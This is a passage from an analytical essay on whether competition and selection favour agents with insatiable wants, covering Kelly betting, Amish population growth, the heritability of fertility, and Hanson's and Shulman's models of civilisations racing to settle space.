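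None of the three curves introduced earlier meets the assumptions exactly. On the linear curve, each further unit is worth as much as the last. On the hard-stop curve, units beyond the stop are worth nothing. The levelling-off curve has a finite marginal value at zero. A curve that is logarithmic up to one unit of consumption and levels off exponentially above that meets all the assumptions. *Market Selection* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2009) uses one like it. A satiable trader with this curve would survive in an economy of limited size if nobody else had a higher index.

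### Why growth brings the curve back in

Blume and Easley warn that their conclusion may fail if total resources grow too quickly. Yan (2008) studied a growing economy in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* and found that survival there depends on patience, the accuracy of beliefs and relative risk aversion. Relative risk aversion, written γ, is the percentage by which the marginal value of consumption falls when consumption rises by 1%. It is 0 if value is linear in consumption and 1 if value is logarithmic.

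Blume and Easley work through a simple version in which markets are complete, γ is constant for each trader and total resources grow at a steady rate g. Their calculation amounts to ranking traders by

ρ + γg + D

The trader with the lowest total ends up with everything. Suppose the economy grows at 2% and two traders both have accurate beliefs. One discounts at 1% and has γ = 2, so its total is 1% + 2 × 2% = 5%. The other discounts at 3% and has γ = 0.5, so its total is 3% + 0.5 × 2% = 4%, and it ends up with everything despite being much less patient. The more patient trader expects to be richer later and to get little from extra consumption then, so it has less reason to save.

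Although γ is called risk aversion, Blume and Easley point out that the result would be the same in an economy without risk. The result depends on how readily people postpone consumption when they expect to be richer. On the levelling-off curve, γ equals αc, so it rises with consumption. With α = 1, γ is 4.6 when an owner consumes 4.6 units and 100 when it consumes 100. However patient an owner with this curve is, its score eventually exceeds that of any owner whose γ stays constant. This agrees with the simple model, where even an owner who did not discount the future lost nearly all of its share.

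Two satiable traders can both keep a large share of a growing economy. Kogan and colleagues consider two traders with the same utility curve, one of whom is always wrong about the economy. If the economy stays bounded in size, the mistaken trader vanishes, as Blume and Easley proved. If it grows steadily and the traders' wants level off exponentially, the mistaken trader's share of consumption approaches one half. The other trader consumes more, but the gap grows far more slowly than the economy, so it becomes negligible as a share of the total.

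The same arithmetic applies to differences in patience. If two owners with α = 1 discount at 1% and 3%, the gap between their yearly consumption widens by only 0.02 units a year. Kogan and colleagues show that selection on beliefs works whenever relative risk aversion has an upper limit, and that it can fail if risk aversion rises with consumption, even very gradually. A world in which everyone's wants level off could therefore keep a variety of owners for a very long time, but it would lose that stability if someone with a linear or logarithmic value and enough patience to save joined it.

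Selection can also take a long time. Yan called it "excessively slow", based on his estimates for realistic markets. If two owners both have logarithmic utility and their discount rates differ by one percentage point, equal fortunes take about 460 years to reach a ratio of 99 to 1. That is too long to matter to most investors, but short compared with the time spans involved in worries about selection.

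When markets are incomplete, the result can reverse, and people who overestimate the return on saving can displace those who judge it correctly. Blume and Easley construct an example in which two traders save in a single asset. One correctly believes that the asset doubles their money each period, and the other wrongly believes that it triples it. The optimist saves more because of the higher expected return, and loses nothing on bets because the market offers no way to bet against that belief. By the tenth period, the better-informed trader has only 2.5% of their combined wealth.

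### Favourable bets

Accumulating quickly often means taking risks. Suppose an owner can repeatedly bet any fraction f of its wealth at even money, and wins 60% of the time. In ten typical rounds it wins six and loses four, which multiplies its wealth by (1 + f)⁶(1 − f)⁴. This is largest when f is 20%. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) calls betting for the fastest long-run growth the Kelly rule, after J. L. Kelly, who described it in 1956.

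| Stake | Average growth per round | Long-run growth per round |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 4% | 2.0% |
| 40% | 8% | −0.2% |
| 100% | 20% | Ruin |

The middle column averages over everyone who might make the bet, including a few extremely lucky people. The last column gives the rate that almost every individual bettor approaches after enough rounds. Larger stakes raise the average, but beyond 20% they make the typical bettor worse off.

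An agent whose value is linear in wealth cares only about its expected wealth, so it stakes everything each time. If each bet has a 60% chance of doubling the stake, the agent's chance of surviving ten rounds is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. If it survives, it has 1,024 times its original wealth, so its expected wealth is still 6.2 times the original amount. An agent that stakes 20% of its wealth each time has an expected wealth of only 1.5 times the original amount, but it will never be ruined.

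These odds come from outside the market. When traders bet against each other, prices adjust to their beliefs. In the economies of fixed size that Blume and Easley studied, a trader with accurate beliefs who comes to dominate also moves prices to match the true probabilities. A bet on an event with a 60% chance then costs 60% of its payout, so no favourable bet is left. The Kelly rule matters most where opportunities are new or competitors haven't yet priced them correctly.

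### Many gamblers at once

Selection could still favour linear agents if there were enough of them. Suppose 1,000 linear agents start with one unit each, and each stakes everything on its own coin every round. After ten rounds, all but about six are ruined, but those six hold about 6,200 units between them. That is more than four times the total held by 1,000 cautious agents who staked 20% of their wealth each round, which would be about 1,480 units.

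Their lead doesn't last, because after twenty rounds there is a 96% chance that all 1,000 are ruined. With a million agents at the start, the expected number of survivors would stay above one for only 27 rounds, and with a billion it would stay above one for 40. Blume and Easley make a similar criticism of Bradford DeLong and colleagues, who had argued that reckless traders could gain as a group even while each trader's share eventually fell. That argument works only if there are infinitely many traders, because in a finite group, if every member's share goes to zero, the group's share does too.

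The group can last if the number of separate bets grows along with its wealth. If each winner divides its two units between two successors, who then bet on separate coins, the number of agents grows by 20% a round on average. A line that starts with one agent has a one in three chance of lasting forever, and the chance that 1,000 such lines all die out is practically zero. A single rich agent could do the same by spreading its wealth over many small independent bets. But this doesn't change its expected wealth, so a strictly linear agent is indifferent between spreading its bets and staking everything on one coin. Like the owner with a surplus of 20 units, it may survive or disappear depending on a choice that its preferences don't determine.

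In biology, reproduction divides the stake among many individuals. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, argue that natural selection favours neutrality towards risks to the number of offspring when each individual's luck is independent. A large population then grows at the average rate, because good and bad luck cancel out across its members. With 100% staked on the coin, that rate is 20% a round.

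Luck no longer cancels out when the agents share a bet. If they all stake everything on the same coin flip, they all double their wealth or all lose it, and the chance that any of them is left after ten rounds is again 0.6%. Dividing the winnings among successors doesn't help, because the successors also win and lose together. Agents would share a bet if, for example, one financial crash could hit every investor, or if everyone relied on a technology that could fail.

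Robson and Robalino conclude that evolution should have made people more averse to shared risks than to individual ones. They report experiments by Oprea and Robalino that found such a difference even when only the people in the laboratory shared the outcome. However, the predicted difference disappears in a model where births and deaths happen continuously at rates that don't depend on age, though it generally returns once the rates vary with age.

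The selection worry applies if even one linear agent gets lucky and then stops betting everything, but such an agent's preferences give it no reason to stop. With 1,024 units, staking everything on the next shared coin flip still has the highest expected value, as it does after every further win. The linear agents most likely to survive are therefore those that limit their stakes for some other reason, such as a rule, a law or a lack of large enough bets.

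## The Amish and growth in numbers

A population whose members each want only a modest amount can still need more every year if it keeps growing. The Amish are a Christian community, mostly in the rural United States, whose churches restrict modern technology and whose members travel by horse and buggy. Elizabethtown College's Young Center (2026), in its *Amish Population Profile 2026*, estimates that North America had 421,200 Amish adults and children in June 2026, up from about 318,390 in 2017. Hardly any outsiders join. The population grows because families average five or more children, and at least 85% of those children join the church as young adults.

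According to the Young Center, the Amish population doubles about every 20 years. If it had always grown at that rate, there would have been only about 5,300 Amish in 1900. Amish America's *The Amish Population Has Grown Over 130% Since 2000* (2025) implies a doubling time of about 21 years since 2000. Growth has been slightly slower since 2017, and it was only 2.5% in the latest year. One slow year is weak evidence of a lasting slowdown, because these figures are estimates and the rate varies from year to year. It was 3.4% in the year to 2022, for example.

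The table projects the 2026 population forward at three rates.

| Rate | Doubling time | Population in 2126 | Population in 2226 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Young Center's rule of thumb | 20 years | 13 million | 431 million |
| Average for 2017–2026 | 22 years | 9 million | 211 million |
| Latest year | 28 years | 5 million | 58 million |

At the fastest rate, there would be more Amish in 2226 than there are people in the United States today, and about 440 billion in 2426.

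### Why the projection is not a forecast

Land would run short long before then. The Young Center lists fertile farmland at reasonable prices among the reasons the Amish start new settlements, and they started 43 in the past year. Many Amish already work outside farming, so a shortage of farmland would not necessarily stop their growth. But families who no longer farm or live in the country may not want as many children.

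More children might also leave. A couple with five children now keeps about 4.25 of them in the church, which is more than twice the number needed to replace the parents. If only 40% of the children stayed, the population would stop growing. It would also stop growing if 85% stayed but families shrank to about 2.4 children. (Both figures ignore early deaths and people who never have children.)

The Amish also depend on a state that other people run. EBSCO's *Amish Culture* notes that they are exempt from military drafts, from attending school until the age of sixteen and from social security. A country can easily grant these exemptions to roughly one person in 800, but it could hardly extend them to most of its population, because too few people would be left to serve in its army.

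### Limited wants and unlimited demand

Suppose a community of 100 people has land that yields 1,000 units a year, and each person needs one unit. If the population doubles every 20 years, it will need all 1,000 units after about 66 years. From then on, the community must stop growing, let its members fall below their saturation points or get more land. The community now competes for land as if it had an insatiable want, although none of its members has one.

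Amish parents don't need to aim at this growth or care whether the Amish become a larger part of the world's population. A wish for five children is satiable, because a couple who have five have all they wanted. If Amish children want similar families and stay in the church, the Amish will still grow faster than groups with smaller families. This is a problem for premise 1 of the selection worry, which says that insatiable agents acquire the most. People with satiable wants could displace everyone else and still end up poor, because there are so many of them.

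### Whether large families will reverse population decline

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of selection is strong enough to matter worldwide. In many countries, women now have fewer children on average than the 2.1 or so needed for a generation to replace itself. If people who want large families pass that wish on, their descendants should become more common and the average birth rate should rise again.

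Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, modelled this for genes. The heritability of fertility is the proportion of the variation in how many children people have that is due to genetic differences between them. Studies of twins and families in modern populations tend to put it between 0.2 and 0.4, and Collins and Page used 0.3.

Selection works in their model because large families produce more of the next generation. If five couples have one child each and another five have three each, the average couple has two children. But 15 of the 20 children come from families of three, so the average child comes from a family of 2.5. Let f be the average number of children per woman, θ the size of family that the average child comes from, and h² the heritability. Then in each generation, apart from random variation, fertility changes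 by

Δf = h²(θ − f)

With the spread of family sizes that Collins and Page assume, θ is always one more than f, so fertility rises by 0.3 children every generation, however high it already is. They apply this only to countries where fertility has already fallen to a low level. For the world in 2100, they project 2.21 children per woman and 12.4 billion people, compared with 1.82 and 11.3 billion under the United Nations' method, which does not include heritability.

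Collins and Page acknowledge assuming that no new way of life or change in circumstances will push fertility down again. Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, object that in Collins and Page's model fertility always rises in these countries, although it fell over the previous half century.

Arenberg and colleagues use a different model, which covers culture as well as genes. Women are of a high-fertility or a low-fertility type. Let F be the number of daughters that a high-fertility woman has, and p the proportion of them who become high-fertility women themselves. If nobody joins from the other type, the high-fertility group grows only if

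p × F > 1

A population can shrink even if its high-fertility women have more than one daughter each, because too many of those daughters may switch to low fertility. The high-fertility group can still gain share. In one of their examples, high-fertility women have 1.2 daughters on average, of whom 80% keep their mother's type, and low-fertility women have 0.33 daughters, of whom 25% switch to high fertility. The high-fertility type eventually makes up about three quarters of the population, but the population still shrinks by about 1.3% a generation.

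For the Amish, F is about 2.5 and p is about 0.85, so p × F is about 2.1, far above the threshold. Arenberg and colleagues' other argument is that F tends to fall. In the 48 mostly developing countries they studied, the number of children women had by the age of 30 had fallen in all but two. It had also fallen in each of the 16 groups into which they divided Indian women. In the United States, religious women have more children than non-religious women, but the number of children per woman fell by about 20% in both groups between those born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s.

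Galiani and Sosa (2025), in *Composition Beats Collapse*, reach the opposite conclusion with a model in which parents also choose how much effort to put into passing on their identity. In their simulations, high-fertility groups whose children stay in the group become a larger share of the population until the total population grows. This happens when they sort Americans by religion, but when they sort them by race, the population shrinks. The religious version assumes larger differences between groups. It also uses the completed family sizes of older women, who had more children, while the racial version uses birth rates from 2023. The growth may therefore come partly from out-of-date birth rates.

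Geruso and Spears (2026) report in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* that in 24 countries, the average number of children women have over their lifetimes has fallen below 1.9 for women born in a particular period, and in none of them has it since returned to 2.1. Robin Hanson adds in *How Long Will Population Fall?* (Overcoming Bias) that selection did not visibly reverse the decline of ancient empires either, so he is suspicious of the claim that it is about to do so now. A co-author of the heritability paper replied that anyone who expects a permanent decline must explain how culture can keep outweighing an effect that builds up with every generation.

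*Perpetually Declining Population?* (2023), a blog post, suggests why such an effect might be hard to see. Before reliable contraception, a desire for sex was enough to produce children, so evolution did little to favour a desire for children as such. It may be favouring that desire now, but in large, varied groups, whatever is lowering fertility overall could hide the change. The post concedes that biology may have little influence on family size.

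The record supports Geruso and Spears about the next few generations. It is weaker evidence about the next thousand years, because averages for whole countries would not reveal a group as small as the Amish. Such a group could gain share even while shrinking, as long as it shrank more slowly than everyone else. But its values might not last. Hanson expects that if the Amish replaced everyone else, their culture would drift as ours has, unless they were better at limiting change.

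### Imas and Trammell on who inherits the future

In June 2026 the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell discussed this kind of selection on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Patel suggested that competition among AI systems, and among firms that use them, would favour those that save the most and seek ever more of some resource, such as computing power.

Imas gave an evolutionary reason to think that people's preference for other people would last. Suppose one person is happy with an AI therapist, and another feels an almost moral aversion to handing such relationships over to a machine. Imas thought the second person was clearly more likely to find a mate and have children. When Patel objected that this depends on how people reproduce in the future, Imas agreed and added, "I'm not making a prediction".

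Trammell replied that a taste for human company need not affect how much people save. Two people who lose interest in extra capital equally quickly should save about the same amount. But if one of them never loses interest, perhaps because they want to explore the universe, that person will save more and in the long run have "most of the wealth". Almost all of this person's spending would go on things that capital produces, so workers' share of the economy's income would become negligible.

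Imas was talking about population and Trammell about wealth, so both could be right. Suppose two communities each start with 1,000 people and 1,000 units of wealth. In one, the population grows by 3% a year and wealth by 2%. In the other, the population stays the same and wealth grows by 5%, with all rates compounded continuously. After a century, the first community has 95% of the people and 5% of the wealth.

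But a growing population needs more resources, and wealth per head in the first community has fallen from 1 unit to 0.37. If each person needs 0.4 units, its members dropped below their saturation point after about 92 years and may not be able to afford such large families for much longer. By Arenberg and colleagues' test, Imas's argument also holds only if people who prefer human company have enough children who share that preference, and nobody has measured whether they do.

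Work can support a growing population, as it does for the Amish, whose children grow up to earn their own living. This depends on labour remaining valuable. Imas pointed out that if people had all the capital they wanted, the return on it would fall and the rich would spend more, which could help keep people employed. In reply to a question from Patel, Trammell said that a single greedy industrialist who always wanted more robots could undo this by raising the value of robots and lowering labour's share of income.

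Trammell's prediction depends on owners continuing to save, and Imas objected that the great industrialists of the past built libraries and then died. Trammell accepted that this was why people with a limitless appetite for wealth had not already taken over. They left their money to children who squandered it or to foundations that spent it. He called these events "dissipation shocks".

Arenberg and colleagues' condition can be adapted to fortunes. A fortune's share of the economy grows only if Fp > 1, where F is the factor by which the fortune outgrows the economy between one succession and the next, and p is the proportion of it that reaches a successor who will also keep saving. If the fortune grows at 5% a year, the economy grows at 3% and owners change every 30 years, F is about 1.8, so p must be more than about 55% at each succession. If owners lived for 300 years, F would be about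 400, and p would need to be only about 0.25%.

Imas agreed that living forever would change a lot in his account. But people who live longer also have more time to change their minds. If an owner has a 2% chance each year of losing interest in saving, the chance that they are still interested after 300 years is about one in 430. On average, this risk cancels the two-point advantage in growth.

An institution might be more constant. Patel suggested that rich people who care more about accumulating wealth than about their children having it could leave it to a trust, if they found a way to make the trust pursue the same aim. He also argued that fortunes were harder to preserve before index funds, which buy a slice of the whole market. A small fraction of companies produced most of the growth, and a family that had not invested in those companies fell behind.

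Imas conceded that Trammell and Patel would be right about anyone who wanted accumulation for its own sake, but he thought people don't usually want that. He had no answer to the suggestion that a few exceptions might be enough. The lottery answers support his view of most people, but they can't show how long the exceptions would last.

Both arguments treat having descendants and accumulating wealth as separate activities, but they are the same for a von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from whatever it finds. Patel used the probe as an example of an agent that always wants more, because each solar system it occupies lets it reach others.

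## Two civilisations settling space

A civilisation that sends out von Neumann probes has to decide how much of each new solar system to use for further probes and how much to keep for living there. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled how competition would affect that choice. He concluded that settlers at the frontier would use almost all their resources to expand further.

### The race at the frontier

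In Hanson's model, a probe lands near a star and builds a colony from local resources, and the colony then launches more probes. Technology has stopped improving, so everyone has the same designs to choose from. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star, so it goes to whoever arrives first. Colonies have different values and act on them independently.

Suppose a colony starts with one unit of capital, which doubles every year. Each probe costs one unit, and one probe in a thousand survives its flight. After ten years, the colony can spend all its capital on 1,024 probes, about one of which will found a new colony. If it waited another year, it could found about two. But colonies that launch after ten years save a year at every stop compared with those that launch after eleven, so after a hundred stops they are a century ahead. A colony that kept a tenth of its capital for its own enjoyment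 would need about eight extra weeks to launch the same number of probes, and its descendants would fall behind in the same way.

Hanson shows that at a stable frontier, an average of only one probe from each colony survives. If more survived, some colonies could launch fewer probes earlier and pull ahead. The settlers who win this race have what he calls "infinite patience" about investments whose returns keep up with the frontier, but they give less weight to returns that fall behind it.

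Few settlers would stay in the places they had reached. Those who fell behind by accident would share their ancestors' preferences, so they would hurry after the frontier. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks. Settlers would use up whatever supports rapid growth and ignore resources that take longer to exploit, which might include most starlight. He suggests that such a wave could have passed our solar system long ago, leaving little for astronomers to notice.

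In a mailing-list exchange, *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Wei Dai suggested that the pressure for speed might apply only at the borders between competing regions, leaving their interiors largely untouched. Hanson doubted the interiors would stay untouched for long, but said someone would have to work out a model to find out.

The astronomer Michael Papagiannis had predicted in 1984 that selection would instead favour satiable values, because only civilisations that replaced material growth with non-material goals would survive, and they would fill the galaxy. But his argument requires practically every expansionist civilisation to fail before it spreads, because one that had already settled many stars would be hard to destroy.

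### Expanding first and spending later

Carl Shulman replied to Hanson in 2012 with a story about two civilisations that start close together, at about the same time, in an otherwise empty reachable universe. The Eudaimonians, named after the Greek word for flourishing, turn solar systems into large numbers of people with rich, happy lives. The Locusts care only about expanding as fast as possible, and create much less happiness, or even misery. If the Locusts were bound to take almost everything, nobody could do much to prevent the waste. But an even split without waste could be half as good as the Eudaimonians having the whole universe.

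Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts, because they could expand at nearly full speed until they reached the most distant galaxies and only then turn to creating happy lives. In the earlier economic model, the owner with a linear value never spent anything because waiting another year was always better, but the Eudaimonians have a reason to stop waiting because the reachable universe has an edge.

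The Eudaimonians have to carry their values with them, which slows them slightly. Shulman supposed that any probe would need an AI system, star maps and a huge library of technical knowledge, perhaps many exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Instructions to create happy lives later, or simply to obey orders sent later from behind the frontier, might add a billionth to this. Data storage would weigh little compared with a probe's engines, factories and shielding, so the instructions might slow travel by only one part in a trillion. Over ten billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall a hundredth of a light-year behind the Locusts and, at close to the speed of light, would arrive less than four days after them.

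The Eudaimonians would also have to burn resources for speed when the Locusts did. Shulman gives the example of taking solar systems apart to build rockets with a one in ten trillion chance of reaching the frontier. Early on, a faster probe might have a vast number of descendants, so even such a gamble could eventually produce more happy lives. As the universe filled up, less would be left to win, and the Eudaimonians would have no reason to burn the last places they settled.

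Launching fast probes may use only a small share of a civilisation's resources. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, notes that the volume from which a civilisation can gather fuel grows with the cube of its radius. A civilisation could gather enough fuel within our solar system to launch probes at 87% of the speed of light. Even for probes so fast that collisions with ancient background light would start to create new particles, the region would need to be only 464 times as wide. Sandberg makes an exception for a race in which everyone has reached the speed limit. Competitors might then launch enormous numbers of probes, each with a small chance of arriving first.

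### Why the race has to end

If unclaimed stars extended without limit in every direction, the faster of two civilisations would eventually surround the slower one and take virtually everything beyond it, however small the difference in speed. Shulman points out that a speed penalty of one in a trillion, negligible over ten billion light-years, would be overwhelming over a trillion trillion light-years.

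But the expansion of space carries distant galaxies away too fast for anything to catch them. Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that even light leaving Earth today could never reach a galaxy more than 16.5 billion light-years away. About 20 billion galaxies lie within that distance. Selection for speed can operate only until settlers have reached those galaxies.

How much the Eudaimonians would get can be worked out roughly. Let d be the distance between the two starting points, r the distance to some galaxy, and θ the angle between the direction of that galaxy and the direction pointing straight away from the Locusts. The Locusts have about d cos θ farther to travel. If p is the speed penalty, the Eudaimonians fall behind by pr on the way, so they arrive first if

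pr < d cos θ

The table uses Shulman's figure of 10 light-years for d and assumes that both civilisations travel at close to the speed of light and send probes everywhere.

| Speed penalty | Eudaimonian share of the reachable universe |
|---|---|
| 1 in a trillion | 49.9% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 44% |
| 1 in a billion | 3% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.003% |

Shulman's guess could therefore be too low by a factor of a hundred and the Eudaimonians would still get nearly half. With a penalty of one in a billion, they would be only ten years late after ten billion light-years, and the Locusts could easily lose more time than that to failed probes or poor landing sites. If such accidents were common, the Eudaimonians' share would be closer to half than the table shows. But a penalty of 1% would put them a hundred million light-years behind.

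The limit depends on the universe's expansion continuing to accelerate, as the standard model of cosmology predicts. Ord warns that some evidence casts doubt on this model. If the acceleration stopped, selection might have much longer to act, and even a tiny penalty could decide the outcome.

### Whether the values would survive the journey

In the discussion of Shulman's argument, one reader worried that a probe that lost its instructions to create happiness might do slightly better at the frontier and leave more descendants. By Shulman's figures, this advantage would be too small to matter before the race ended. But the Eudaimonians could also lose their values without any selection, if enough colonies lost the instructions by accident.

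Shulman thought this unlikely because computers can compare several copies of their data and correct errors. If three copies each have an independent one in a million chance of being wrong at a particular point, a majority vote gets that point wrong only about three times in a trillion. Probes would have reason to use such methods because, as Bostrom argues, an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later. He allows that an agent might drop part of its goals if storing that part took too many resources relative to its chance of ever being useful. The Eudaimonians' instructions take almost no resources to store, and the plan depends on using them.

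The more stops a line of probes makes, the more reliable the copying has to be. Covering ten billion light-years with a stop every ten light-years takes a billion stops. If each stop carries a one-in-a-billion chance that a colony permanently loses its values, only 37% of colonies still have them at the end. Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, assumes that journeys are fairly short and that no probe can reliably cross a million light-years in one voyage.

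Sandberg considers much longer journeys. He reports that a probe travelling at half the speed of light could stop only once every billion years and still get nearly as far as one that constantly restored its speed. By Ord's figures, it could reach 90% of the galaxies within its range in about sixty stops. Even if one colony in a thousand lost its values at each stop, 94% would still have them after sixty stops. Longer journeys also mean fewer generations in which the selection Hanson describes could occur, so his dispute with Shulman depends partly on how far a probe can fly without stopping.

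Besides the danger of copying errors, colonies in different galaxies might deliberately change their values for reasons that nobody at home foresaw. Ord notes that such a change could be so great that we might say new civilisations had replaced the original one.

### Patience and defence

Hanson partly agreed with Shulman, accepting that whoever controlled a large part of the early frontier could end up with a large part of the unburned resources. But they would first have to compete as aggressively as everyone else, and use a place for their own ends only once it was too far behind the frontier to make much difference. He thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that building self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a person that patient.

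This requires extreme patience. According to Ord, travellers at a constant speed would need about 30 billion years to reach half of the galaxies they could ever reach. Someone who discounted the future by only a billionth a year would value a happy life 30 billion years away at about a ten-trillionth of one today. However, colonies far behind the frontier can start sooner.

Hanson also referred Shulman to his 2008 chapter, which changes the picture of the wildfire. There, settlers can use a tiny fraction of their resources to leave some people behind without losing much ground at the frontier. If a few stayed at every star, or even at only a few stars, they could soon fill the region behind the frontier with life. Selection works only weakly against leaving people behind. The civilisations that own a region long afterwards would therefore be those whose ancestors did well at the frontier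 and also left settlers in the region.

This result assumes that settled systems can keep out invaders. Hanson thinks they could, because sending an invasion force between stars would use more resources than the invader could gain. Sandberg adds that defenders could destroy their resources rather than surrender them, which would leave an invader worse off. But he notes that this would not deter an invader who wanted something other than resources, and Hanson allows that long-distance weapons might destroy a system using few resources. The Locusts could be such an invader, because once no empty galaxies remained, they might see an attack on the Eudaimonians as the only way to keep expanding.

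The reader who raised the problem of altered goals also suggested that defence might absorb all the resources settlers had won. Shulman conceded that defence could interfere with very long-term plans, such as using a system's energy slowly over trillions of years, when lower temperatures would allow more computation. He replied that settlers could at least use their resources quickly. That might not help the Eudaimonians much, since Sandberg cites an estimate that using resources too early could reduce what those resources can achieve by a factor of 10³⁰.

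### A people who need only one galaxy

Shulman's argument shows how the Eudaimonians, whose value is insatiable, could compete with the Locusts without giving up their aims, but it doesn't explain why a satiable people would compete at all.

A civilisation that needs only one galaxy might still send probes to others for protection. Settlements around its home could form a buffer against a hostile neighbour, and more distant ones could provide insurance. If each galaxy it held had an independent 1% chance of disaster, holding five would reduce the chance of losing them all to one in ten billion. This motive weakens quickly, because a few galaxies provide nearly all the safety that independent settlements can offer. More settlements would not help against a danger that affected all of them at once.

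They might also want information or something to trade. In the exchange with Shulman, one reader doubted that anyone could profitably ship materials between stars, but thought that probes might send home scientific knowledge. Shulman replied that within a galaxy, slow shipments over millions of years could return a mass as large as Jupiter's and burn only a moderate part of it on the way. This wouldn't work for distant galaxies, but a satiable civilisation might trade those to an insatiable one, perhaps as part of an agreement to divide space. Unlike insurance, trade could give a satiable civilisation a reason to claim as many galaxies as it could reach.

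Even a weak motive might be enough, because a civilisation that owned a galaxy would need only a small fraction of its resources to launch probes. Sandberg estimates that the mass of one solar system could supply and power thousands of tonnes of probes for every star in the reachable universe, travelling at 96% of the speed of light, assuming perfect conversion of mass into energy. A civilisation with no motive at all would be like the owner with 20 units of surplus capital, whose preferences did not determine whether to reinvest it.

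### Starting late

A civilisation without rivals loses very little by waiting to settle space. Ord calculates that the reachable universe shrinks by about one part in five billion each year. Even after 150 billion years, when every other group of galaxies had become unreachable, a civilisation here could still settle the Local Group, which consists of our galaxy and 54 others.

If a civilisation has a rival, even a short delay could be disastrous. If it starts t years after the rival and both travel at speed v, it arrives first only where vt < d cos θ. Its share is (1 − vt/d)/2, or zero if the delay is long enough for the rival to cross the distance between them. The table again assumes that both travel at close to the speed of light and keep whatever they reach first.

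| Delay | No rival | Rival 10 light-years away | Rival a million light-years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | almost 100% | 25% | 50% |
| 10 years | almost 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 100,000 years | almost 100% | 0% | 45% |
| 1 million years | 99.98% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 billion years | 80% | 0% | 0% |

In the cases marked 0%, the late civilisation keeps only what it had already settled. If that was one solar system and its people needed a whole galaxy, they would be far below their saturation point. If one solar system was enough for them, they would lose only the chance to expand.

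A late civilisation could catch up if it had faster probes. If space were not expanding, probes travelling at 91% of the speed of light could leave 120 million years after probes travelling at 90% and still overtake them within ten billion light-years. But Sandberg finds that when two groups have the same technology and can see each other's plans, the one with more resources wins, because it can send a faster probe to every target.

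The poorer group can sometimes recover by settling nearby stars first. In Sandberg's example, one group starts with 80% of a solar system's resources and reaches a star 200 light-years away in 240 years. Its rival would need 361 years if it left at once, but can get there in 214 if it first gathers resources from its neighbourhood. To win, it must spend between 7 and 40 years gathering them. The richer group loses only because it doesn't do the same.

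A satiable majority might prefer to stop anyone from racing. Hanson thinks it could do so only for a limited time. While the home system is still growing and inventing quickly, it can send later, better-equipped expeditions after anyone who leaves without permission. Once progress slows and enough independent settlers are far away, no central power can catch them.

A civilisation that arrived too late might still find resources to live on. In Hanson's 1998 model, the first wave ignores resources that grow too slowly, and slower waves could follow and use them. A wave travelling at 79% of the first one's speed would cover about half the volume that the first one did. People who want a comfortable galaxy don't need rapid growth, so what remains might suit them, unless settlers from the first wave had stayed behind to claim it.

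### Stopping early

A satiable people could instead start on time and stop once they had enough. The table shows what they would keep at different stopping distances, assuming they matched the Locusts until they stopped and took half the galaxies within that distance.

| Stopping distance | Galaxies kept | Share of the reachable universe |
|---|---|---|
| 300 million light-years | 60,000 | 0.0003% |
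| 1 billion light-years | 2.2 million | 0.01% |
| 5 billion light-years | 280 million | 1.4% |
| No stop | 10 billion | 50% |

At 300 million light-years, they would have 60,000 times what they needed, but the Locusts would have more than 300,000 galaxies for each of theirs. Hanson wrote in *The Great Filter* that settlers who travel too slowly, linger too long or choose not to replicate become outnumbered. Being outnumbered would not harm these people if settled galaxies were easy to defend. Otherwise, they could lose everything by stopping early, and they might have to keep expanding or arm themselves.

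A satiable people would have to defend themselves against distant rivals for about 150 billion years. After that, the expansion of space would prevent anyone outside their own group of galaxies from reaching them. Ord notes that new stars could go on forming for between one trillion and 100 trillion years, so most of the age of stars would still lie ahead. A satiable people therefore have a reason to settle their whole group, because a rival inside it could still reach them. For an even chance of surviving the first 150 billion years, their risk of conquest would have to be about one in 200 billion a year.

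### Whether a long view requires an insatiable value

In *Long Views Are Coming*, Hanson expects competition to favour long planning, and he sees this as the continuation of a trend. Animals plan for parts of a chase, farmers learned to plan for a year, and modern organisations can make modest plans over a few years. He would be glad if agents who plan much further ahead came to dominate, because nobody would then neglect the distant future, though he has misgivings about powerful organisations whose preferences conflict with those of the people alive at the time.

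A long view and an insatiable value don't require each other. The wish for one village to flourish forever, discussed earlier, takes a long view but is satiable. Locusts could always want another star without ever thinking beyond the next launch, and they might even keep up at the frontier if their inherited habits happened to suit it.

Hanson complains in *Long Views Are Competitive* that people who claim to take long views mostly discuss what they want and assume that someone can control competition. A satiable people who took his advice would closely watch their neighbours' launches, since they could lose a galaxy they needed for trillions of years by delaying ten years. They would have good reason to send probes early and claim more than they could use. Once they felt safe, though, a longer view would give them no more reason to expand, while the Eudaimonians would continue to the last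 reachable galaxy. Competition could therefore favour long views and still leave satiable peoples with a tiny share of the universe.

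## Tokugawa Japan and the need to accumulate for defence

Under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed it from 1603 to 1868, Japan stopped expanding for more than two centuries and then had to arm quickly against states that had kept expanding. The warlord Toyotomi Hideyoshi had invaded Korea in the 1590s, and forces from Satsuma, a domain in southern Japan, had invaded the Ryukyu Islands (now Okinawa) in 1609. But in 1635 the shogunate banned Japanese from sailing abroad, and in 1639 it excluded Portuguese ships. From 1641 the Dutch were the only Europeans who could trade with Japan, and they did so on Dejima, a small island at Nagasaki. Japan then fought no foreign war until the 1860s.

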